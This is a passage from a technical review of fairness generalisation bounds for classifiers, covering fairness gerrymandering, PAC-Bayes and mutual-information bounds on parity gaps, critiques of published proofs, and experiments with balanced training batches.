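Kearns and colleagues use the term *fairness gerrymandering* for cases like that of the earlier lender, who satisfied parity by sex and by race but refused all white women and all Black men. The term applies even when nobody intends the result. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that later experiments often found substantial differences between such subgroups after common fairness methods had equalised the rates for each attribute separately.

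Requiring parity for every possible subgroup is unworkable, because the people a lender refused are also a subgroup, and their approval rate is zero. Kearns and colleagues give the similar example of the people a classifier gets wrong, and describe demanding fairness for such a group as overfitting a fairness constraint. They therefore require fairness only for groups defined in advance by simple rules about protected attributes.

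With d yes-or-no protected attributes, there are 2^d groups to check if each group is defined by a subset of the attributes. Kearns and colleagues note that the required sample grows only in proportion to d. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate, for every group, what share of all applicants both belong to it and get approved. For a fixed classifier, a margin of 0.05 and 95% certainty, Hoeffding's inequality gives these sample sizes:

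| Protected attributes | Groups | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 876 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,124 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,510 |

These numbers look low because the margin applies to a share of all applicants rather than to the group's own approval rate. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, a margin of 0.05 is five times the group's share, so the estimate is no use for judging how the lender treats its members.

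The fairness criterion of Kearns and colleagues has the same feature. They multiply the difference between a group's approval rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and require the product to stay below a limit γ. In the example with four equal groups, the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Ferrara and colleagues object that this kind of weighting makes even a severe gap look negligible if the group is very small. Kearns and colleagues consider it necessary to make some allowance for small groups, since a sample may contain hardly any of their members. For equalized odds, Woodworth and colleagues instead compare rates within groups so that small groups count fully, but the required sample then grows as the rarest combination of group and label gets rarer.

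Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, prove a guarantee for any finite list of pairs of groups, with demographic parity as a special case. The guarantee uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely a class of models can fit random labels. If the class is simple enough, guaranteeing a margin of 0.1 with 95% certainty takes about 260,000 pairs of people for one comparison and 967,000 for a million comparisons. Group size again affects what the margin means. If one group is half the population and the other a tenth, only 5% of random pairs contain one person from each, so even a gap of 1 counts as 0.05 and falls inside the margin.

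Searching the groups can be harder than collecting the data. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated group is essentially the same problem as learning to predict the lender's decisions from protected attributes. No efficient method exists in the worst case, but ordinary learning algorithms often do well on real data.

Kearns and colleagues tested their method on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. A learner searched for accurate classifiers, and an auditor searched for groups with unusual false positive rates, defined by 18 attributes mostly related to race. The resulting classifiers ranged from 21% error with no detected unfairness to 12% error with a weighted unfairness of 0.025. Always predicting low crime would be wrong about 30% of the time. They measured everything on the training data, so the experiment shows that the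 search is feasible but does not test whether the fairness carries over to new communities.

### Distributions over models

Uniform convergence gives the same margin however strongly training favours some rules over others. *PAC-Bayes* bounds take this into account. They are related to the bounds of Laakom and colleagues, which depend on how much information the trained model contains about its training data.

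Before seeing the data, the lender gives every model a weight, and these weights form the *prior*, π. Training changes them, and the new weights form the *posterior*, ρ. For each applicant, the lender draws a model at random according to ρ and uses it to make the decision. The penalty for changing the weights is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(ρ‖π), which is the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) over models h drawn from ρ. It is zero if the weights don't change. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over a million models and the posterior puts all of it on one, the divergence is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8.

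Oneto and colleagues (2019, 2020) derived the first PAC-Bayes bound for fairness, which covered only equal opportunity. Bastian and colleagues generalise it to any gap between two groups' average losses, including the true parity gap. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true gap ≤ training gap + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√n₀/δ)) / 2n₀) + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√n₁/δ)) / 2n₁)

The derivation follows the Hoeffding calculation, with a PAC-Bayes bound for each group's rate in place of Hoeffding's inequality. The result holds for every posterior at once, so the lender can use the data to choose one. The table shows the margin above the training gap for a uniform prior over a million rules and δ = 0.05.

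| Posterior | Divergence | Margin with 1,000 and 1,000 people | Margin with 1,000 and 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the prior | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Spread evenly over 1,000 rules | 6.9 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| A single rule | 13.8 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

For a single rule, this is slightly worse than the uniform convergence margins of 0.19 and 0.40. The advantage appears when the posterior stays spread out. The lender must choose the prior without using the training data. A poor prior makes the bound looser, but the bound still holds.

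Bastian and colleagues obtain a tighter version from an inequality by Seeger that takes account of the rate itself. If q is a group's measured rate and p its true rate, the inequality limits

kl(q‖p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

instead of the plain distance between them. This gives a highest and a lowest plausible rate for each group. The bound on the gap is the highest rate for one group minus the lowest for the other, taking whichever order gives the larger result.

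The new bound is much tighter when approvals are rare or nearly universal, because such rates vary less from sample to sample. In the table's middle row, each group has 1,000 people and the training gap is zero. The new bound on the true gap is then 0.05 instead of 0.17 if the lender approves 2% of each group, but the two bounds are almost identical if it approves half of each.

### Majority votes

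These bounds apply to a lender that draws a new model for each applicant, but most lenders would prefer to give the same applicant the same answer every time. One way to do this is to use the majority vote of the models, weighted by the posterior.

A fairness guarantee for the random procedure does not carry over to the majority vote. Suppose 51% of the voting weight favours approving each man and 49% favours approving each woman. Random draws approve 51% of men and 49% of women on average, a gap of 0.02. The majority vote approves every man and refuses every woman, a gap of 1. By a standard result, the vote's error rate is at most twice that of the random procedure, but this does not bound the gap, because bounding a difference between two rates requires lower limits as well as upper ones.

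Bastian and colleagues solve this with a formula from Leblanc and Germain (2025). For one group, let r be the share of people the vote refuses. Let a be the average voting weight for refusal among the people the vote refuses, and b the average weight for refusal among the people it approves. The random procedure's refusal rate is then a · r + b · (1 − r), so

r = (random procedure's refusal rate − b) / (a − b)

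Limits on the three quantities on the right give limits on r. The PAC-Bayes bound supplies the limits for the random procedure, and the limits on a and b come from calculating how evenly the voting weights could split into two camps.

In the simplest version, if the weights can split no more evenly than 95 to 5, the winning side always has at least 95% of the weight, so a is at least 0.95 and b is at most 0.05. If the random procedure's refusal rate is between 0.41 and 0.59 in each group, the vote's refusal rate is between about 0.38 and 0.62, and its parity gap is at most 0.24. But if the weights can split 55 to 45, the formula gives only a range of 0 to 1 for the vote's refusal rate, so the bound is useless.

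### Training a classifier to minimise its own bound

Since all these limits can be calculated from the training data, Bastian and colleagues use them as the target of training. Their algorithm minimises

(1 − λ) · (bound on the error rate) + λ · (bound on the gap)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of fairness. It first adjusts the posterior by gradient descent for the random procedure. For a majority vote, it then sets the smallest weights to zero, shifts weight from small components to large ones, and scales up the weights, continuing each step as long as the bound improves. These changes make an even split of the votes less likely.

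They tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) and MEPS (15,839 people from a US survey of medical spending), with two sensitive attributes for each. The voters were rules that compare one feature with one threshold. They kept 20% of each dataset for testing, repeated each experiment five times, and selected the settings with the best average bound on the gap. The table gives their results for majority votes. The last column, added for comparison, is the test gap plus Hoeffding's 95% margin for a test set of that size.

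| Dataset and attribute | Test error | Test gap | Bound from training data | Hoeffding limit from test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 20.3% | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.08 |
| Adult, race | 20.3% | 0.015 | 0.041 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS, sex | 36.3% | 0.149 | 0.242 | 0.30 |
| COMPAS, race | 36.3% | 0.170 | 0.271 | 0.30 |
| German Credit, sex | 29.4% | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.34 |
| German Credit, age | 29.4% | 0.039 | 0.192 | 0.42 |
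| MEPS, sex | 15.1% | 0.045 | 0.398 | 0.12 |
| MEPS, race | 15.1% | 0.063 | 0.389 | 0.14 |

On three of the four datasets, the bound from the training data is lower than the limit from the test data, which is impressive for a bound that uses the same people for training and checking. It helps that the training set is four times as large as the test set, and that the test limit relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores that rates near 0 or 1 vary less. A sharper calculation on the test data would narrow the difference, especially for German Credit.

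A poor classifier can also have a tight bound on the gap. In German Credit, 70% of applicants have good credit, so approving everybody would be wrong 30% of the time, and the trained vote does barely better. The random procedure trained on COMPAS by sex has a test gap of only 0.023 and a bound of about 0.13, but it is wrong 49.4% of the time, compared with about 47% for approving everybody. Bastian and colleagues selected models by their fairness bound, a criterion that a classifier close to a coin toss can easily satisfy.

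They report that for the random procedure their bound is about equal to the one generalised from Oneto and colleagues, or tighter, but their table of numerical results shows the opposite. For German Credit by sex, it lists 0.278 for the new bound and 0.099 for the old one. The row labels must have been swapped, because with about 250 training cases in one group and 550 in the other, the old formula cannot give less than 0.15 at any confidence level.

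The majority votes on MEPS have by far the loosest bounds. For sex, the bound is 0.398 although the test gap is 0.045. Bastian and colleagues think this is probably because MEPS has the most features, which makes the final adjustments to the voting weights harder. At the chosen confidence level, the bound rules out a true gap above 0.398 but is compatible with a gap of zero, so it is not evidence that the classifier treats men and women unequally. A regulator who ranked lenders by their bounds could penalise those with small groups or complicated models.

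To show that a lender violates demographic parity, an auditor needs a lower bound on the true gap. If the auditor tests a fixed classifier on 1,000 men and 1,000 women and measures a gap of 0.12, the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality is 0.094, so the lower bound on the true gap is 0.026. With only 100 women, the margin rises to 0.195, and the same measured gap does not rule out exact parity.

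## Bounds based on how much a model reveals about its training data

A model can overfit a sample only if training made it depend on that sample. If a lender picks its rule by rolling a die, the rule does not depend on the 100 applicants in the training sample, so its parity gap on them is on average the same as on a fresh sample of that size. Laakom and colleagues use mutual information to measure how much a trained model depends on its sample, and derive upper bounds on the fairness generalisation error from this measure.

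### Information and overfitting

The mutual information I(W; S) between the trained parameters W and the training sample S is the average amount by which seeing the model reduces uncertainty about the sample. It is zero for the lender with the die. The formulas below use natural logarithms, so they measure information in nats. A fair coin toss carries ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

A lender that uses its training data to choose one of k rules reveals at most ln k nats about that data through its choice, which is 2.3 nats for ten rules and 13.8 for a million. It reveals less if it would choose the same rule for almost every possible training set, or if it adds randomness to the choice.

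Suppose ten rules each approve half of all men and half of all women, and their decisions are unrelated to one another. A lender picks the rule with the smallest empirical fairness risk on a training sample of 50 men and 50 women. The chosen rule's risk averages about 0.010 on the training sample and 0.077 on fresh samples, so the average fairness generalisation error is about 0.067. The choice reveals at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of information about the training sample.

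The penalty in PAC-Bayes bounds is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior. Its average over samples is lowest when the prior is the mixture of models that training produces over all possible samples, and this minimum equals the mutual information I(W; S). A lender can't calculate this prior because it depends on the unknown population.

Mutual information can also be infinite, for example if one of the model's parameters is the average income in the training file, stored to unlimited precision. A bound based on I(W; S) is then useless, even if the model hardly overfits.

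### Theorem 1 and its proof

Write V for the features and sensitive attributes of the n people in the sample, without their labels, and B for 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of men and women. Applied to the whole sample, Theorem 1 of Laakom and colleagues is

fairness generalisation error ≤ √( (n/2) · E[B²] · I(W; V) )

The theorem also allows the bound to be calculated from subsets of m people, where m is any number from 2 to n. In that version, m replaces n, the group sizes are those in the subset, and the bound is the average over all subsets of size m.

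The proof first bounds how much the empirical fairness risk can change when one person in the sample is replaced. If a man replaces a man, only one term in the men's sum changes, so the risk changes by at most 1/(n₀ + 2). If a woman replaces a man, both groups' sizes and sums change, and the risk changes by at most B. With 50 men and 50 women, B is 2/52, or 0.038.

The Efron–Stein inequality limits how much the risk of a fixed model varies between samples. It bounds the variance of any function of independently drawn people by adding up the effect of redrawing each person. If no replacement can change the risk by more than B, each person contributes at most B²/4, so the variance is at most v = (n/4) · E[B²]. For 50 men and 50 women, v is 0.037, a standard deviation of 0.19. This limit is cautious, since the actual standard deviation is about 0.06 for a rule that approves half of each group.

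The third step uses the variance to bound the *exponential moment*, which is the average of e^(λ · deviation). Here λ is any number, and the deviation is the risk on one sample minus the model's average risk. Because exponentials grow so fast, this average is large if big deviations are at all common. The proof cites Hoeffding's lemma to conclude that the exponential moment is at most e^(λ²v/2).

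Mutual information enters in the last step. The proof compares a trained model on its own training sample with the same model on an unrelated sample. A result called the Donsker–Varadhan representation limits how much an average can differ between these two situations. For every positive λ, it gives

error ≤ I(W; V)/λ + λv/2

The best choice of λ makes the two terms equal and gives the theorem's bound, √(2v · I(W; V)). With v = 0.037 and one nat of information, each term is 0.136 and the bound is 0.27. Negative values of λ give the same limit in the other direction, so the bound applies to the absolute value of the error.

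### Labels and group sizes

Bounds on ordinary overfitting usually depend on how much the model reveals about the whole sample, including the labels. Theorem 1 leaves out the labels because the parity gap depends only on people's predictions and groups, not on who repaid.

For example, suppose half of all applicants repay, regardless of their features or sex. A lender gives every applicant the same score, equal to the share of its 100 past applicants who repaid. The score contains about 3.0 nats of information on the labels, but none on anyone's features or sex. The fairness generalisation error and the bound are both zero. If I(W; V) included the labels, the bound for 50 men and 50 women would be 0.47.

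Labels still matter indirectly. If repayment depends on income, a model fitted to the labels also reveals something about incomes, and this counts towards I(W; V).

The bound depends on the group sizes through B, which for a given sample size is smallest when the groups are equal. With 100 people and fixed group sizes, the bound is 0.27 times the square root of the mutual information for 50 men and 50 women, and 0.67 times the square root for 90 men and 10 women. Laakom and colleagues describe this as the first bound on fairness overfitting to show explicitly how group imbalance affects it, and this led them to try balancing the groups within training batches.

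The second factor is hardly an improvement on the 0.71 that a much simpler argument gives for any group sizes, using only the fact that the empirical fairness risk lies between 0 and 1. Laakom and colleagues compare their theorem with a factor of 1.41 because their version of the simpler argument uses Hoeffding's lemma with a larger constant than necessary.

### Two problems in the proof

The proof has two weak steps. The objections to them come from reworking Laakom and colleagues' June 2025 preprint, the only version listed as of February 2026, not from a published critique.

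The first problem is the use of Hoeffding's lemma, which applies to a quantity that stays within an interval of known width. The proof only bounds the variance. A quantity with a small variance can still occasionally take large values, and these dominate the exponential moment. Suppose a quantity equals 0.99 with probability 1% and −0.01 otherwise. Its average is zero and its variance is 0.0099. For λ = 5, the proof's formula gives an upper bound of 1.13 on the exponential moment, but the true value is 2.35.

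The *bounded-differences method* closes this gap when the group sizes are fixed, for instance because the lender deliberately collected records of 50 men and 50 women. It reveals the people in the sample one at a time and follows how the expected risk shifts. A man can shift it only within an interval of width 1/(n₀ + 2), and a woman only within one of width 1/(n₁ + 2). Hoeffding's lemma applies to each of these shifts, and combining them gives

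error ≤ √( ½ · [n₀/(n₀ + 2)² + n₁/(n₁ + 2)²] · I(W; V) )

The result is stronger than the original. The table shows the number that multiplies the square root of the mutual information for 100 people.

| Men and women | Factor in Theorem 1 | Factor from bounded differences |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 70 and 30 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 98 and 2 | 1.84 | 0.26 |

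Theorem 1 assumes that replacing any of the 100 people could have the largest possible effect. With 90 men and 10 women, replacing a woman can change the risk by 1/12, but replacing a man can change it by only 1/92. When men and women are counted separately, going from equal groups to 90 and 10 raises the factor by about half, whereas in Theorem 1 it more than doubles.

For the lender that chose among ten rules, Theorem 1 gives an upper bound of 0.41 on the error, and the repaired version gives 0.21. The actual error was 0.067. If the group sizes vary by chance, the repaired argument needs an extra term, because the average measured gap depends on the group sizes and the trained model may reveal something about them.

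The other problem affects only subsets smaller than the sample. The proof treats the risk on the full sample as the average of the risks on its subsets, which is correct for an ordinary error rate but not for a parity gap. Suppose a model approves one of two men and one of two women, so the full gap is zero. Of the four possible pairs of a man and a woman, two get matching decisions and have a gap of 0, and two get different decisions and have a gap of 1, so the average gap is 0.5. Adding the 2s to the divisors and including the two same-sex pairs lowers the average only to 0.19.

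This can be a problem because the subsets don't always exaggerate the gap equally in the training data and in fresh data. Suppose a lender has two rules that make unrelated decisions, and each rule approves half of all men and half of all women. The lender looks at two men and two women and picks the rule that approves an even number of the four. If both rules do so, or neither does, it tosses a coin to choose between them.

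The lender's choice reveals nothing about any three of the applicants, because the fourth is equally likely to make the number each rule approves even or odd. The mutual information is therefore zero for every subset of two or three people, and so is the bound. But a rule that approves an even number of the four has an average risk of 0.125, while one that approves an odd number always has a risk of 0.25. The lender's chosen rule approves an even number three times out of four, so its training risk averages 0.156, compared with 0.188 on fresh samples. The fairness generalisation error is 0.031, although the theorem implies it is zero. If men and women are equally common and their numbers vary by chance, the error is about 0.01, which still contradicts the theorem.

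The example shows that small subsets can't be relied on for better bounds, even though they appear to give them. A model can depend on a combination of people without depending on any few of them, and the parity gap is a property of the combination. With 100 people and equally common groups, the factor for pairs is 0.71 instead of 0.27, but an average pair accounts for at most 2% of the information, so the bound from pairs is at most 0.10 times the square root of the full mutual information.

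### Versions with paired samples

Estimating how much a neural network's parameters reveal about a sample is impractical. Laakom and colleagues therefore also derive bounds for the paired version of their definition, in which a coin toss splits each of n pairs of people between the training and test samples. These bounds use *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the model reveals about the coin tosses to an observer who already has the data on all 2n people.

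This makes the information finite, because 100 coin tosses contain at most 69 nats, however much the model memorises. But the factor is larger, because each coin toss affects both the training risk and the test risk, so B now includes the group sizes in both samples. With 50 men and 50 women in each sample, the factor in the published formula is 0.54 instead of 0.27.

There are four versions, which measure the information about the coin tosses in different things:

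| Theorem | What the observer sees |
|---|---|
| 2 | The model's parameters |
| 3 | Its predictions for the people in the pairs |
| 4 | Two fairness risks |
| 5 | The difference between two fairness risks |

Each of these can be calculated from the one before, and a calculation cannot add information about the coin tosses. The information term therefore never increases from one theorem to the next.

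The reduction can be large. Suppose a lender stores the names of its training applicants in an unused part of the model file, but makes its decisions by a rule it fixed in advance. The parameters reveal all 100 coin tosses, or 69 nats of information, while the predictions reveal nothing about them. The generalisation error is zero, so only the bound based on predictions is accurate.

Another model might give a score of 0.9 to everyone in its training sample and 0.1 to everyone else, so its predictions reveal all the coin tosses. But if both samples contain 50 men and 50 women, the parity gap is zero in both, and the fairness risks reveal nothing about the tosses. The error is again zero, but only the last two versions reflect this.

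Theorem 5 is also much easier to compute. Suppose someone knows which coin tosses agreed with the first one, but not how the first one landed. The 200 people then fall into two known halves, and the first toss decides which half was the training sample. The theorem only requires estimating how much one number, the difference in risk between the halves, reveals about a single toss, which is a standard statistical task. Laakom and colleagues contrast the theorem with an earlier PAC-Bayes bound by Oneto and colleagues, which they consider impossible to compute for deep neural networks.

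The proofs of the paired versions reuse both weak steps, and Theorem 5 has a further problem, also found by reworking the proof. A single coin toss contains at most 0.69 nats of information, so with 50 men and 50 women in each sample, the bound for the whole sample can't exceed 0.54 · √0.69, or 0.45, whatever the training method. But the earlier lender that memorised its training applicants can exceed this. It approves half of the men and half of the women it was trained on, and among all other applicants it approves every man and no woman. Its risk is zero in training and 50/52 on the test sample, so its error is 0.96, more than twice the largest value the bound can take.

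The contradiction gets worse as the sample grows. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women in each sample, the theorem would limit the error of every training method to 0.05, but the memorising lender's error would be almost 1.

The proof uses the first coin toss incorrectly. It bounds the exponential moment using a model that is independent of all the coin tosses, but the information term accounts for only one of them. The real model still depends on the others and may have memorised one of the two halves completely. The bound is large enough to avoid this problem for subsets of two people, but the averaging step fails for subsets that small.

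### How closely the bounds tracked the measured error

Laakom and colleagues computed the bound from Theorem 5 for neural networks trained on COMPAS and Adult. For each training size n, they drew 2n people from the dataset 21 times and split each draw into training and test halves 50 times. Each plotted point therefore summarises 1,050 training runs.

They report that the bounds consistently captured the measured error, and that on COMPAS the bound and the error had a strong linear relationship. They show this in plots but don't give a correlation coefficient or the average distance between bound and error. They tried four ways of estimating the information term and found Ross's 2014 method the most robust.

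This is good evidence that the estimated quantity rises and falls with fairness overfitting in ordinary neural networks, so it could be useful for comparing training methods even if the theorem behind it needs correcting. It is much weaker evidence for a guarantee, because the memorising lender would exceed the whole-sample bound and tests on networks that overfit only moderately wouldn't reveal this. The paper does not state which subset size the experiments used, so it is unclear which of these problems matters for the plotted values.

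Estimation error is another reason for caution, because the information estimate within each draw uses only 50 splits. The bound depends on the square root of the information, so small errors can change it considerably when the true value is close to zero. With 50 men and 50 women in each sample, a whole-sample estimate of 0.02 nats instead of zero would raise the bound from zero to 0.08.

Anyone who has trained the model 1,050 times and has the test halves can find the error in these experiments more simply, by averaging the difference between test risk and training risk. The bound was meant to add a guarantee and an explanation of which factors matter, and both depend on the proof.

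### Equalized odds

Laakom and colleagues extend the method to equalized odds, where the risk is the sum of two gaps, one for each label. The bound in Theorem 6 therefore depends on how much information the model reveals about the whole sample, including the labels.

A sample now has four cells, one for each combination of group and label. The proof limits the effect of replacing one person by 2/(k + 2), where k is the number of people in the smallest cell. For the whole sample, the bound becomes

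error ≤ √( 2n · E[1/(k + 2)²] · I(W; S) )

With 100 people and 25 in each cell, the factor is 0.52, about twice the factor for demographic parity. With 45 men and 5 women for each label, it is 2.02. The measured risk for equalized odds is always below 2, so in the second case the bound is useless once the model reveals roughly one nat of information about its training data.

Most of this increase again comes from treating everyone as a member of the smallest cell. With fixed cell sizes, the bounded-differences method gives factors of 0.26 and 0.35. Small cells still make overfitting harder to rule out, but by much less than Theorem 6 implies.

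Theorem 7 is the corresponding version for a single risk difference. Laakom and colleagues also sketch an extension to four possible labels and predictions. They find that the number of predictions does not affect the limit, because changing one person moves at most one prediction to another category.

### From the training gap to the true parity gap

Zamani and colleagues prove a related theorem about the distance between the true parity gap and the gap measured on the training data. As in their definition of the measured gap, p₀ and p₁ are the shares of men and women in the population. If the trained model reveals at most κ nats about the features and sensitive attributes in its sample, their Theorem 14 states that

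average distance ≤ (1/p₀ + 1/p₁) · √( (κ + ln 2) / 2n )

Because each group's figure is an ordinary average over people, the proof can apply the standard information bound to each group and add the results, without the variance argument or the averaging over subsets. The theorem limits the size of the deviation in a typical run, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. To account for this, the proof adds a binary variable that records the direction of the deviation. This variable contains at most ln 2 nats of information, which gives the ln 2 term in the bound.

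The table shows the limit for 10,000 applicants.

| How the lender chose its rule | κ | Equal groups | One group is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Picked from ten rules | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Picked from a million rules | 13.8 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

If the lender also keeps the measured gap below some tolerance, the average true gap is at most that tolerance plus the figure in the table. To reduce that figure to 0.05 when choosing among a million rules, the lender would need about 46,000 applicants if the groups are the same size, or about 358,000 if one group makes up 10%.

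The older method is better for a choice from a list. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women, combining Hoeffding bounds for a million rules gives a margin of 0.09 with 95% probability. With 9,000 men and 1,000 women, it gives 0.13, less than half of the 0.30 in the table. These margins use the actual group sizes, so they cover a slightly different measured gap, but they hold for an individual lender and not just on average. The information bound is better when the model reveals much less about its training data than the logarithm of the number of candidates, or when the candidates can't be counted.

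Zamani and colleagues argue that a rare group needs a larger sample because the weights 1/p₀ and 1/p₁ give its members a larger range and variance, so the larger sample is not an artefact of information theory. The comparison with Hoeffding suggests that their method also increases the sample needed. Their proof uses the range of each weighted prediction, which is 1/p for a group with population share p. The squared range is therefore 1/p², but the variance is only of order 1/p, because most people in the sample don't belong to the rare group and contribute zero. The theorem requires a sample that grows with 1/p², whereas bounds based on the number of people in each group require one that grows with 1/p.

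The theorem also covers lenders that train in several rounds and use each round's results to plan the next. The lender adds up what each round reveals beyond the earlier rounds. For ten rounds with ten options each, κ is at most 23 nats, and the limit for 10,000 applicants in equal groups is 0.14. The total has to include anything that influenced later decisions, such as approval rates by sex on the training data. Measuring each round separately can miss information, because two results can reveal nothing individually but a great deal together. For example, a lender could publish a file encrypted with a random key in one round and the key in the next.

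Zamani and colleagues prove a similar result for parity measured by the mutual information between predictions and groups, but it is much less useful in practice. For yes-or-no decisions, two groups, 10,000 applicants and κ = 13.8, the margin is 0.69 nats, the largest value this mutual information can take. With a million applicants, the margin is still 0.11 nats.

### Hiding the sensitive attribute

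The condition of Theorem 14 limits what a trained model reveals about both the features and the sensitive attributes in its sample. Limiting only what the model reveals about the sensitive attributes does not satisfy this condition, so the measured gap can still be unreliable, as Zamani and colleagues warn.

Suppose ten rules each approve 40% of men and 52% of women but otherwise make unrelated decisions. A lender tests them on 50 men and 50 women and picks the rule with the smallest gap in approval rates. Because all ten rules have the same true approval rates, the lender is equally likely to pick any of them, regardless of which applicants are men and which are women, so the choice reveals nothing about anyone's sex. Yet the chosen rule's measured gap averages about 0.02, while its true gap is 0.12. With 1,000 such rules, the lender would almost always find one with a measured gap of exactly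 zero.

Theorem 14 is consistent with this result because the choice reveals up to 2.3 nats about features and sex together. With only 100 applicants, the theorem allows an average distance of up to 0.49 between the true and measured gaps.

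## Experiments on fairness overfitting

Researchers measure how much a particular network overfits on fairness by training it on one part of a dataset and comparing its parity gap there with its gap on another part. An upper bound on fairness overfitting does not show this amount. Laakom and colleagues made the comparison with COMPAS and Adult, in the experiments they used to check their bounds.

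### Overfitting with and without a fairness penalty

The experiments used training sets of 250 to 2,500 cases from COMPAS and 7,500 to 20,000 from Adult, with gender or race as the sensitive attribute. Each result comes from 1,050 training runs (21 random draws, each split 50 ways).

The baseline was a network trained only to predict the label. Three other methods added a penalty for departing from demographic parity. DiffDP penalises the difference between the groups' average scores. HSIC (Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) penalises a broader measure of dependence between scores and groups, which can also detect differences in the spread of scores. Prejudice Remover penalises an estimate of the mutual information between predictions and the sensitive attribute. Laakom and colleagues also tested two methods that adapt DiffDP to equalized odds and equal opportunity.

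On COMPAS with gender as the attribute, the baseline and all three parity methods had larger gaps on the test data than on the training data, especially with few training cases. Some of the parity methods overfitted slightly less than the baseline, while others overfitted more, sometimes twice as much.

It makes sense that a penalty can increase overfitting, because it makes the algorithm choose parameters that have a small gap on the training sample. But a penalised network can overfit twice as much as the baseline and still be fairer. For instance, its gap might be 0.01 in training and 0.05 on the test data, while the baseline's gaps are 0.12 and 0.14.

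### Balanced batches

Neural networks usually train on small batches of cases, adjusting their parameters after each batch. Laakom and colleagues tried drawing half of every batch from each group, because group imbalance loosens the bound in their Theorem 1. The table shows the average test gap with and without balancing for the smallest and largest training sets.

| Dataset and attribute | Method | Smallest training set | Largest training set |
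|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, gender | DiffDP | 0.056 → 0.042 | 0.026 → 0.003 |
| COMPAS, gender | HSIC | 0.101 → 0.059 | 0.098 → 0.008 |
| COMPAS, gender | Prejudice Remover | 0.128 → 0.106 | 0.136 → 0.126 |
| COMPAS, race | DiffDP | 0.053 → 0.045 | 0.017 → 0.005 |
| COMPAS, race | HSIC | 0.088 → 0.069 | 0.055 → 0.016 |
| COMPAS, race | Prejudice Remover | 0.159 → 0.144 | 0.151 → 0.142 |
| Adult, gender | DiffDP | 0.038 → 0.020 | 0.038 → 0.020 |
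| Adult, gender | HSIC | 0.026 → 0.009 | 0.026 → 0.007 |
| Adult, gender | Prejudice Remover | 0.027 → 0.008 | 0.026 → 0.007 |
| Adult, race | DiffDP | 0.083 → 0.063 | 0.084 → 0.063 |
| Adult, race | HSIC | 0.087 → 0.026 | 0.086 → 0.018 |
| Adult, race | Prejudice Remover | 0.035 → 0.011 | 0.031 → 0.006 |

Balancing reduced the gap in all 60 comparisons that Laakom and colleagues list, and at least halved it in 33 of them. By the printed values, the gap fell by a factor of ten or more only once, for HSIC with 2,500 COMPAS cases and gender as the attribute, so the captions' description of a consistent reduction by an order of magnitude is an exaggeration. With Prejudice Remover on COMPAS, the gap always fell by less than a fifth.

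These results are test gaps, so they support the theory only indirectly. A test gap is the training gap plus whatever the model adds by overfitting, and balancing could reduce either part. Laakom and colleagues also plot the generalisation error for COMPAS with gender, but their tables don't include it.

The table suggests that balancing mostly reduced the training gap. Without balancing, the HSIC gap by gender was 0.101 with 250 COMPAS cases and 0.098 with 2,500. Overfitting should shrink over that range, so unless the training gap grew by the same amount, most of the 0.098 was already present in training. On Adult, the gaps without balancing changed by at most 0.004 between the smallest and largest training sets.

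Balancing also helped more with more data, lowering the HSIC gap by 0.042 with 250 COMPAS cases and by 0.090 with 2,500. If it worked mainly by preventing overfitting, it should help most with little data, when overfitting is worst. Noise may explain part of this pattern, because small test halves inflate the measured gap with or without balancing and can hide some of the improvement.

The link to Theorem 1 is also weaker than it looks, because the imbalance factor in the theorem depends on how many men and women the training sample contains. Balancing the batches does not change those numbers, only how often the algorithm uses each person. If women make up a fifth of the sample, the algorithm uses each woman four times as often as each man. This could affect how much the model reveals about the sample, but the theorem does not predict the direction of the effect.

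A simpler explanation is that balanced batches make the penalty more accurate. In a batch of 100 people with 20 women, the measured gap has about 25% more sampling noise than in a batch with 50 women. With less noise, the model may get closer to parity even on the training data.

Balancing also changes what the network optimises. With the scores within each group held fixed, the standard formula for HSIC is proportional to the square of the product of the groups' shares, so going from 20% women to 50% multiplies the penalty by about 2.4. But balancing gives more weight to errors about women, which can work against parity, so the net effect is hard to predict. To separate these explanations, one could report the training gaps and compare balancing with increasing the weight of the penalty. Adjusting batches for fairness is not new; *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear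 Regression* (2026) cites work from 2021 onwards that tunes training weights and batch composition.

The smallest gaps in the table are probably differences in average scores, not in decisions. Suppose a network had a long-run approval rate of one half for both men and women, and was tested on 2,000 men and 500 women. Chance alone would produce an average test gap of about 0.02, or a little over 0.01 after allowing for the limited size of the COMPAS file. The balanced DiffDP figure is 0.003. Yes-or-no decisions could produce a gap that small only if nearly everyone received the same decision. A lender that applied a cut-off to scores with such a small average gap could still approve men and women at quite different rates.

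### How memorising labels affects each criterion

Suppose a lender's file contains 100 men, of whom 60 repaid, and 100 women, of whom 30 repaid. A large network that memorises all 200 labels predicts this file perfectly. Its training gap under demographic parity is 0.30, the difference in base rates. Its gap under equalized odds is zero, apart from a small distortion if one adds 2 to the divisors.

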